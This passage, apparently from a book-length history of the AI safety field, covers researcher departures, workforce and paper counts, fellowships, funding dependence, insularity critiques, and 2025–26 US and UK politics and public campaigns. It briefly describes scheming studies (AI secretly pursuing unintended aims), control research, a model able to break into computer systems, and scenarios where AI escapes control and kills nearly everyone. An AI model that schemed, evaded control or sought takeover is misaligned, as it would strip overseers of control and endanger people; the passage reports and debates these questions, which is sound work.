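Those who left had usually found that their jobs no longer gave them the influence they had stayed for. Campbell's team no longer existed. Hitzig had joined OpenAI to help it foresee problems, and concluded that it had "stopped asking the questions" she had come to answer. Kokotajlo no longer trusted the leadership and thought he would be more useful if he could speak openly.

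Some took a middle course and changed employers, as Leike did. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can trick machine-learning systems, left Google DeepMind after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) recalls that the Google laboratory he joined in 2018 was by far the best place to do open research on the problems he cared about, and says a lot had changed since. Such a move keeps a researcher close to powerful models, and it means that companies that treat these researchers badly can lose them to rivals. But the new employer is in the same race, and the pressure Sharma had been writing about was at Anthropic, the company Leike and Carlini had chosen.

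Much of the disagreement over whether to stay or leave is about what would happen otherwise. A researcher does the most good by staying if they can get something done that a replacement would not, such as delaying a release or getting chips for a neglected experiment, and by leaving if they know something that outsiders can use. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign led reporters to a contract, and Leike's complaint led them to a promised percentage of computing power, and they could check both. Sharma gave them nothing to check, and Hitzig warned about advertisements that OpenAI had not yet made.

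Numbers and timing also mattered. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, and they won their chief executive's return without having to go. The safety researchers left one at a time or in small groups, usually after the company had made the decision they objected to. Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by August 2024. The company did not replace the Superalignment team, or the computing power it had promised that team, with anything outsiders could measure.

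## How the workforce grew and who gets into it, 2022–2026

Experienced researchers who left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 had many possible employers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the fullest public count of the field, lists about 70 technical groups, more than 40 of them founded in 2022 or later. Beginners had a harder time. Thousands competed for places on training programmes that lasted about three months, and few organisations had permanent jobs for people who still needed supervision.

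### Counting the staff

The count uses full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one. Its compiler made a similar estimate in 2022.

| Kind of work | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, advocacy and other work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

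The last column is the constant yearly growth rate that would turn the first number into the second in three years. For example, technical staff doubled, which is growth of about 26% a year, since the cube root of two is about 1.26.

The compiler gives lower rates, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, but these cover 2010 to 2025, including the slow growth before about 2020. The dataset also gives every organisation its present size from the year it opened, so Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was a new start-up. This inflates the early headcounts and makes later growth look slower. The 30% is also only approximate, because it comes from a straight-line fit, which adds the same number of people each year rather than the same percentage.

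The higher rates in the table overstate growth, because the compiler included more organisations in 2025 than in 2022. On the 2025 list, the organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 386 technical FTEs and 294 others, compared with 300 and 100 in the first estimate. If we start from those figures, yearly growth falls to about 16% for technical staff and 19% for the rest. These rates are probably too low, because they assume that none of these organisations has grown since 2022. But much of the apparent fivefold rise in policy and advocacy work may come from counting more organisations.

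The longer list is broad. It includes 50 FTEs at the European AI Office and 15 at the AI Now Institute, although AI Now had complained that existential risk was eclipsing other harms. It also includes 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work relates to the risks of very advanced AI.

Other readers thought the total was too low. A researcher at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley objected that the post measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, and that it misses academics who do the same research without calling it AI safety, as well as Chinese groups, some of which do use the term. The list gave his centre 10 technical FTEs, but he put the number at about 18. He expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting. The compiler agreed that the count was only a proxy for the size of the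 field, and said he had found organisations with the help of an AI search tool and then estimated their staff from their websites.

Safety staff at the AI companies are especially hard to count. The 2025 list gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic 85 technical FTEs between them. Six months later, Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) gave a much higher figure. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI worked on safety, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, and two or three at xAI. The companies are unlikely to have quadrupled their safety staff in half a year, so most of the gap probably comes from a wider definition of safety work. That definition could include people who moderate content or write policy, but neither it nor the column's method is public.

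Nobody has published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026. In the spring of that year, *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* estimated that the field had "a few thousand" researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, but it did not list them. The figure of 1,100 is therefore still the best documented, though for research it is more likely too low than too high. Even a much larger field would be small beside the AI industry, where OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

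### More papers, mostly by outsiders

Conference papers include some of the research that the headcount misses. In 2026 a team with a grant from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The model labeled 2,328 of them as being about AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
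|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row covers only two of the three conferences, because the third, NeurIPS, had not yet taken place.

The language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The team then searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for the names of known safety organisations and funders. A language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

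In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of these organisations or funders. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could obtain had one. Nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage, but the later years also show a decline, from about a third of all safety papers before 2026 to 16% in 2026. The field's own organisations published more every year, but output from people outside them grew much faster, which supports the Berkeley researcher's point about uncounted academics.

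Some of the increase may reflect a change in how researchers describe their work. The team acknowledges that the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is blurred, and the model was given only abstracts, in which researchers choose how to present their papers. Once safety became fashionable, researchers had more reason to present an ordinary study of robust image classifiers as safety research. The team revised its instructions to the model until the results seemed fair, and it published the model's reasoning for every paper so that others could check. It estimates that it missed about 10% of the links to organisations. It did not try to score how much each paper matters for extinction risk, because language models were poor at this and people disagreed with one another.

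Conference papers also give a skewed picture of what the field's own organisations do. The count includes 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but nine on control, the study of how to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Yet Redwood Research specialises in control, and the British institute has had teams working on it. The count leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where researchers publish much of their safety work.

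### Ten weeks at a time

MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme, led 48 safety papers, more than any other organisation. It pairs people early in their careers with mentors from companies and nonprofits. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered fellows ten weeks of research, with $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. It takes about 120 fellows at a time and began running three rounds a year in 2026.

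Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly 20-fold in three years. The programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate is about 7% if you count only applicants who completed every stage. People quote both 2025 figures, which makes the programme's selectivity look more uncertain than it is.

*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) is one applicant's account of the process. The application took 22 hours: four on the general form, thirteen on forms for particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a trial task. It also required two references, and it did not lead to an offer. yeedrag still recommends putting effort into the general form, since other fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their answers.

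Other programmes are about as selective. Pivotal, another research fellowship, puts its acceptance rate at roughly 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* and calls rates below 5% "very common". It offers a calculator to help applicants decide whether applying is worth their time. For people interested in policy, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offers three months in London and £12,000. AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot programme to begin that September.

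People in the field often repeat that these programmes will train 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026. The number comes from *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, which announced a new programme for people who are not researchers. It is a projection for 20 fellowships, based on public and private information and extrapolated from data ending in late 2024. It can't be compared directly with the headcount of 1,100, because many fellows work part-time and one person can hold more than one fellowship. Even if every place were full-time for three months, the total would be 500 to 625 full-time equivalents.

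That is still a lot of trainees for a field this size. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and found that many organisations could not take on more juniors even when they had the money. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people properly. Organisations short of supervisors therefore look for recruits who can already work alone, and they rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust who have worked with the candidate. Ordinary academic references count for little because "every professor says their students are brilliant", as one interviewee said. A fellowship helps because a mentor can watch the candidate for months and then vouch for them.

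MATS has an interest in finding that fellowships matter, although it sells nothing to its fellows. But its interviewees also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI took over routine experiments, a less convenient prediction for a training programme. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI tools than junior staff because they noticed when AI-written code was badly designed.

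### What happens to the fellows

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum compare the AI safety job market to the one for postdoctoral researchers, who move between temporary posts while waiting for a permanent one. The figures behind the comparison vary considerably in quality.

In one group of 18 MATS alumni, three (17%) were unemployed five months after finishing the programme's extension. Six others were doing independent research, four were studying for doctorates and three had jobs at established organisations. MATS blamed the unemployment partly on a shortage of jobs, but the group is too small to show how common unemployment is among alumni.

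MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni stay in AI safety, and a separate analysis of nine fellowships found a similar share. For that analysis, a researcher used AI tools to extract people's career histories, judged by eye who was working in AI safety, and asked readers to treat the result as a rough guide. MATS also received 123 replies to a 2025 survey of its alumni, but it warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. "Working in AI safety" can mean having a permanent job at a company or another grant that runs out in six months.

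The evidence on repeated fellowships is firmer. Among 647 current and former fellows of the same nine programmes, 139, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 had done one afterwards. This suggests that most fellows do not move repeatedly from one placement to the next. But the sample includes people who had not yet finished their first fellowship, and the figures exclude extensions. About three-quarters of MATS fellows now stay on for another six to twelve months. Longer placements are easier on fellows, but they also delay decisions about what to do next.

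A co-director of MATS has said that many rejected applicants are proficient researchers with no better options. Going through selection repeatedly also strains people, on top of whatever they feel about the subject they are studying.

People in the field disagree about whether the programmes choose the right people. A critic on LessWrong who hires for an organisation in the field complained that by the end of a recent MATS programme, half the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. A member of MATS's leadership called this incorrect and pointed to rising scores on coding tests and better ratings from mentors. He agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, but thought this was good. Each may be right about a different skill. Mentors who need experiments run will rate a good programmer highly, but their ratings are weak evidence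 of whether that person would notice that an experiment was not worth running.

The field also needs people who don't do research. According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, organisations advertising for programme managers or chiefs of staff often receive hundreds of applications but find at most five candidates who meet the core requirements. Those requirements include commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of the field, which experienced managers from elsewhere rarely have. The post counts about 300 fellowship places a year for people who don't want to be researchers. It also announced a programme that took 27 people in its first round, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Some of the shortage comes from how employers define a qualified candidate, since they could also hire capable managers and teach them about AI.

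### One large donor

Many of the programmes and the groups that hire from them depend on the same donor. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than $205 million after January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which also gets most of its funding from the foundation. MATS says it could not run its upcoming programmes without Coefficient Giving and two smaller donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

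Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, according to a guess in a review of the field's hiring needs in spring 2026. The conference papers provide a rough check. In their acknowledgements, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 credit the Future of Life Institute. These figures exclude company and government spending, and the British institute and the AI companies employ many of the field's researchers without the foundation's funding. Independent nonprofits depend on the foundation most, and they are the groups outsiders most want to be independent.

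According to the same review, there are only 30 to 60 grantmakers in AI safety worldwide, and their teams sometimes left promising projects unfunded because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient Giving also avoids some categories of project because of its public position, so people with ideas in those categories have to turn to smaller donors. Applicants who know what the main funder likes are also likely to propose something similar.

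Anthropic's staff are the most likely source of new money. The spring review cited an online prediction market that gave the company an 84% chance of going public by the end of March 2027, and warned that a listing would probably bring in more money than the field was ready to manage. How much the employees will give, and to whom, is still unknown. Their gifts would make the field less dependent on one foundation, but would leave some researchers dependent on people whose wealth rises and falls with the share price of a company those researchers are supposed to scrutinise.

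### The charge of insularity

Ahmed and colleagues, whose 2024 ethnography warned of an intellectual monoculture, describe how someone might enter the field. A computer science student joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads research that members of the same community post on the forums. Eventually she realises that the people who influenced her career are also influencing companies, journalists and governments.

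The researchers asked how this community keeps itself going, and examined four of its activities:

- Web forums and career advice bring people in and direct them to jobs.
- Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive supply a sense of urgency.
- Safety research turns the community's worries into technical problems.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the community has chosen.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that the community's moral convictions have become so closely tied to its claims to knowledge that outsiders need to understand its culture before they can assess those claims. The study largely leaves out rival communities, such as AI ethics researchers, so it is hard to tell how unusual any of this is. Economists and physicists also recruit their students, share jargon and decide which questions deserve prizes.

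Hiring in AI safety depends heavily on personal connections. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a small research team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. The article describes people in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and go out with one another, and whose friends and partners may work for the companies they study. Its sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith. The conference papers suggest that the field is not closed to outsiders, since most safety papers now come from people without a known link to its organisations, though ministers and journalists do not necessarily consult those people.

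A tight circle matters most if it leads to bad research, and the evidence for that is more mixed. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the academic literature and rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. The criticism also shows that insiders disagree. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe noted that academics had joined in too, because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund.

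Another group of researchers criticised studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its makers did not intend. They compared these studies with experiments about fifty years ago in which researchers tried to teach language to apes and overinterpreted the animals' behaviour. People who already fear a rogue AI may read too much into a model's odd answer, and colleagues who share the fear may not correct them. The critics took the risk of scheming seriously but wanted stronger evidence for it.

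Researchers have practical reasons for staying outside the usual academic channels. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have chatbots do their reviews. On LessWrong, a researcher can get detailed criticism within days, but the critics are self-selected and tend to share the writer's assumptions. When Krueger asked people outside universities why they did not publish at conferences, some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

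The companies restrict criticism differently. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. He said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks. He spoke anonymously, so his account is hard to check. If it is accurate, OpenAI's published research would give readers too favourable a picture of AI even if every paper were correct.

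*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes one remedy, a code of conduct for research claims. It treats a claim of safety as a claim that something will not happen. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may still cause a disaster in the remaining 0.1%, so an average score is the wrong evidence. The code's eight principles include independent verification and an explicit account of what remains uncertain. Under the proposal, researchers should provide stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater. A four-level disclosure scale lets them withhold details that would help an attacker or expose a trade secret while still giving someone enough information to check the work.

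A pilot check of ten alignment papers found how far practice is from this standard:

| What the check looked for | Papers out of ten |
|---|---|
| A real discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 |
| Results for the worst case or under attack | 4 |
| Adequate transparency | 1 |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 |

With only ten papers in the sample, the true share of independently verified papers could be as high as 28%. The proposal's author scored all ten himself, and a larger study with a second scorer is under way. The pilot also has no comparison group. Independent replication may be just as rare in the rest of machine learning. In that case the field would be no worse than its neighbours, but it would still fall short of what its own claims about the stakes require. In a separate audit of eight papers, the scoring scheme produced good agreement (a kappa of 0.79,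 where 1 is perfect), which shows that people can apply it consistently. Nobody has yet tested whether following the scheme makes the research more reliable.

A researcher who adopts such rules alone will publish more slowly than rivals who don't, so the proposal relies on conferences, companies and funders to apply them. The field's dependence on one donor would help. If Coefficient Giving paid for outside replication and required it for large grants, many independent groups would have to open their work to people they did not already know.

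## Loss of favour in Washington and the turn to public campaigning, 2025 to mid-2026

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety tests with the government, and the American AI Safety Institute had begun under it. Three days later, Trump's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

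In February 2025 governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series Britain started at Bletchley Park. Vice President JD Vance told them that an earlier summit had been about safety and that he was there to talk about opportunity. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. More than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration, but the United States did not, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) report in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*. Britain also refused to sign, complaining that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*.

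The refusals did little harm to safety researchers, since the declaration dealt mostly with access, human rights and sustainability. Vance's speech was worse for them because it showed that, fifteen months after the Bletchley summit, the American government was treating AI safety as an obstacle to growth.

### Safety becomes security

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute three days after Vance spoke. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". It would study weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, with a new team on criminal misuse, but not bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who feared a catastrophe lost little, because the government had dropped the topics that their critics accused them of neglecting.

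The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the pretext of national security. But CAISI would continue testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems and argue against foreign regulation of American companies. Lutnick's list of duties does not mention the risk that a company might lose control of its own model.

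In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie attributes the centre's survival to support from both parties, industry and the public. He works for an advocacy group that wanted it to survive, but the explanation is plausible. Companies liked dealing with a single federal office, and an official with no interest in superintelligence might still want to know whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent.

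### "Doomers" and a campaign fund

By autumn the White House was attacking people in the field directly. On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was frightening people into passing rules that would hurt its smaller rivals. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark of Anthropic, and that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, argued that the safety lobby was a traditional ally of the left and was angry about its lost influence, Fortune (2025) reports. In November, according to Fortune, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

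Krishnan was right about the lost influence but less convincing about the left, since some of the state bills the administration opposed came before Republican legislatures. Officials pressed Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on safety and transparency, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The attacks also made the field's dependence on a few donors more damaging. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, before Sacks's posts, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht observed that senior officials were tracking the money behind safety advocacy and readily dismissed advice they could connect to its major funders.

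In August several of the industry's investors and executives had started Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the network launched with more than $100 million and lists Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among its backers. The network would support candidates who shared its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who did not. By spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, so the launch figure probably included pledges. Lobbyists had already outnumbered safety advocates in 2024. Legislators who sided with the advocates now also had to consider that the network might spend against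 them at the next election.

### Laws in the states

Congress also came close to blocking state regulation of AI. In spring 2025 Republican leaders tried to stop states from regulating it for ten years by withholding federal broadband money from any that did. A group with funding from Meta announced a seven-figure advertising campaign in support of the plan. Opponents included Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, and several Republican senators, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Ninety-nine senators voted to remove the measure on 1 July.

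Leicht attributes the result to popular anger, which Senator Marsha Blackburn and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, used to pressure their party. He thinks PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, contributed far less than Bannon. Safety advocates therefore won their most important federal vote of the year largely because of people outside their community.

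The vote let the states continue regulating AI. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores, built on SB 53 later that year. In 2026 Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

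In California and New York, the companies still did not have to let an outsider check their work. Legislators had passed these laws partly because the requirements were so light. Leicht calls transparency and whistleblower protection "low-hanging fruit", and he is sympathetic to the people who advocate them.

### One office at a time

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, took the argument about extinction directly to legislators. Its fullest account of this work is García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which covers 140 introductory briefings in its British campaign between September 2024 and February 2026. In 126 she met a parliamentarian in person, and in the other 14 only staff. About three-quarters of the sample sat in the Commons or the Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish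 legislatures.

She had no contacts in Parliament when she began. She asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement that cites the scientists' warning about extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Several MPs and staffers told her that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50, supporters started introducing her to colleagues. One politician interrupted her halfway through an explanation to ask what he was supposed to do about it, and after that she brought up practical steps much earlier.

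By 5 May 2026 ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters, and about half of the politicians it met who were not yet supporters signed afterwards, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza. The post compares the campaign with eight other British campaigns and rates its speed at or near the top, with only about three staff on the work. Two members of a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded wrote the post, and they disclose this connection.

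Signatures are also easier to compare than results. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, one of the eight, took three and a half years and ended with an Act of Parliament. ControlAI's campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment. ControlAI's supporters had also signed a call for something milder than a ban, the binding regulation that the government had already promised.

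Over roughly the same period, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza points out that these figures are not directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, who have less power.

ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings of "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. Most were with staff, as lgonza counts 18 members and people from over 90 offices. The Canadian Parliament went further and held hearings on superintelligence, with David Krueger among the witnesses. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea credits the hearings to the group's work.

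Donors did not always want to pay for this kind of work. In spring 2025 Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, appealed for money on the Effective Altruism Forum. The center's usual donors had declined to fund its work persuading Congress to pass strong safety laws, and he expected it to close within 30 days. A few months later Leading the Future launched with its $100 million.

### What members of Congress said

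Some members of Congress had begun to talk like safety researchers by then. In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, said that no one should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe, and announced a bill on the subject. Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of it, but left no time for an answer. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

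Transformer wrote that this would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. But most of the hearing was about beating China, which helps explain why members of both parties felt free to raise the subject. A legislator can sound tough on China by warning that a Chinese system might escape its makers' control, and the same worry applies to American systems.

Ten months later, on 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with executives and academics. Anthropic had just restricted access to its Mythos model because the model could break into computer systems. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes the conversation. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI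 was going to kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Other members asked about pornographic fakes, energy use and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, had no faith that Congress would act in time.

Mythos had more effect on the executive branch than any briefing had. Fortune (2026) reports that Washington increasingly saw advanced AI as a matter of cyberwarfare and infrastructure, and that the administration took up oversight ideas it had previously rejected. On 2 June Trump signed an order that invites companies to submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares this with Biden's requirement, but the new review is voluntary. Some people in the discussions had wanted it to be mandatory.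 Sacks, who had left the White House, kept it voluntary and got the period shortened to 30 days, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The government's own testing centre, CAISI, did not clearly benefit. It had announced new agreements to test companies' models but was then told to take the announcement down, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The June order gave it no role. Later that month the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill to establish a similar centre by law, which would make it harder for a president to leave the testers out.

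### A scenario, a book and a petition

While some advocates worked through legislators' offices, others had started writing for the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. It tells, month by month, how companies might automate their own AI research and reach superintelligence within about three years. In one of its two endings, the leading American company keeps racing China and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone; in the other, the company slows down and people stay in charge. In May Vance, who had dismissed the subject of AI safety three months earlier, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. He was unsure about a pause because China might not take one, and his policy did not visibly change.

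In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody can choose what a superintelligence would want, because companies train their systems rather than design them piece by piece. Like Bostrom, they expect almost any goal to end in catastrophe, and they conclude that governments must agree on a ban. The book became a New York Times bestseller. With Soares on a book tour, MIRI was again doing the public outreach it had given up for mathematics more than ten years before. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders visited MIRI's offices in Berkeley to talk to both men.

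The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence followed in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing it until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support for doing so. Hinton, Bengio and Bannon all signed. By 2026 the statement had more than 130,000 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 pause letter, but AI companies continued their work as before.

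In 2025 some protesters went on hunger strike to be harder to ignore. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and a handful of others fasted in the Bay Area and India. Trazzi had been frustrated by a short PauseAI protest he attended, and he thought companies respond to people who come every day and are "actually annoying". He got press coverage, but DeepMind continued to develop AI.

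Trazzi also organised a march in March 2026, Stop the AI Race, which stopped outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign demanded a pause from anyone not "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke that depended on remembering how OpenAI's board explained firing Sam Altman. The march asked chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did too, a demand that was hard to chant. PauseAI's American branch had more success lobbying that year, when it brought volunteers to Washington and arranged meetings with congressional staff for about 60 of them.

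### Whether to build a movement

AI was unpopular with American voters by then. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cites, its net rating was worse than that of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But a 2025 survey by Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so a campaign that led with extinction would start with its potential supporters' lowest concern. The survey also found women more than twice as concerned as men, though few women work in the field's technical jobs.

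Some campaigners therefore wanted to start from what already worried people. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, said that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would bring out crowds, and that Congress would listen to whichever groups turned up. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests the fear that AI will concentrate wealth and power in a tiny elite as common ground. It also warns that safety advocates who correct people's mistakes about data centres sound as if they think the public is stupid.

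Leicht thinks a popular movement for AI safety would do more harm than good. He argues that such a movement needs demands that stay the same for years, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would soon have been demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can use death counts to decide when to move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure a fall in extinction risk, so he expects other grievances to take over the movement. He also fears that it would undermine the public support that already exists. Senators believed the anger about the ban on state laws was genuine because nobody could show that safety funders had organised it. If those funders pay for a movement, their opponents can call even spontaneous anger fake.

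He proposes small groups with narrow causes instead, such as Encode, a youth organisation that also worked on legislation on child sexual abuse images. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, also worried about accuracy. He told Transformer that safety people and other opponents of AI could not even agree on how much water data centres use.

Leicht's point about fixed demands is hard to answer, but his faith in experts is easier to question. By mid-2026 experts had won some modest state laws and a voluntary federal review, and the review owed more to Mythos than to them. ControlAI's signatures count against the view that the frightening version of the argument must put politicians off, although García Martínez was talking to politicians one at a time over coffee, which is very different from holding a rally.

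Both sides expected a movement to attract extremists. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. Most people disliked them, but home insulation became a national issue and more moderate groups got results. Leicht accepts that moderates can gain this way if the public can tell them apart from the radicals. He doubts the public could do so in AI safety, where the two might share funders.

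In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to direct its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the race down.

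### The attack on Altman's home

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly from a senior member of Stop AI, a protest group with aims similar to PauseAI's. Both groups condemned violence, and nobody was hurt.

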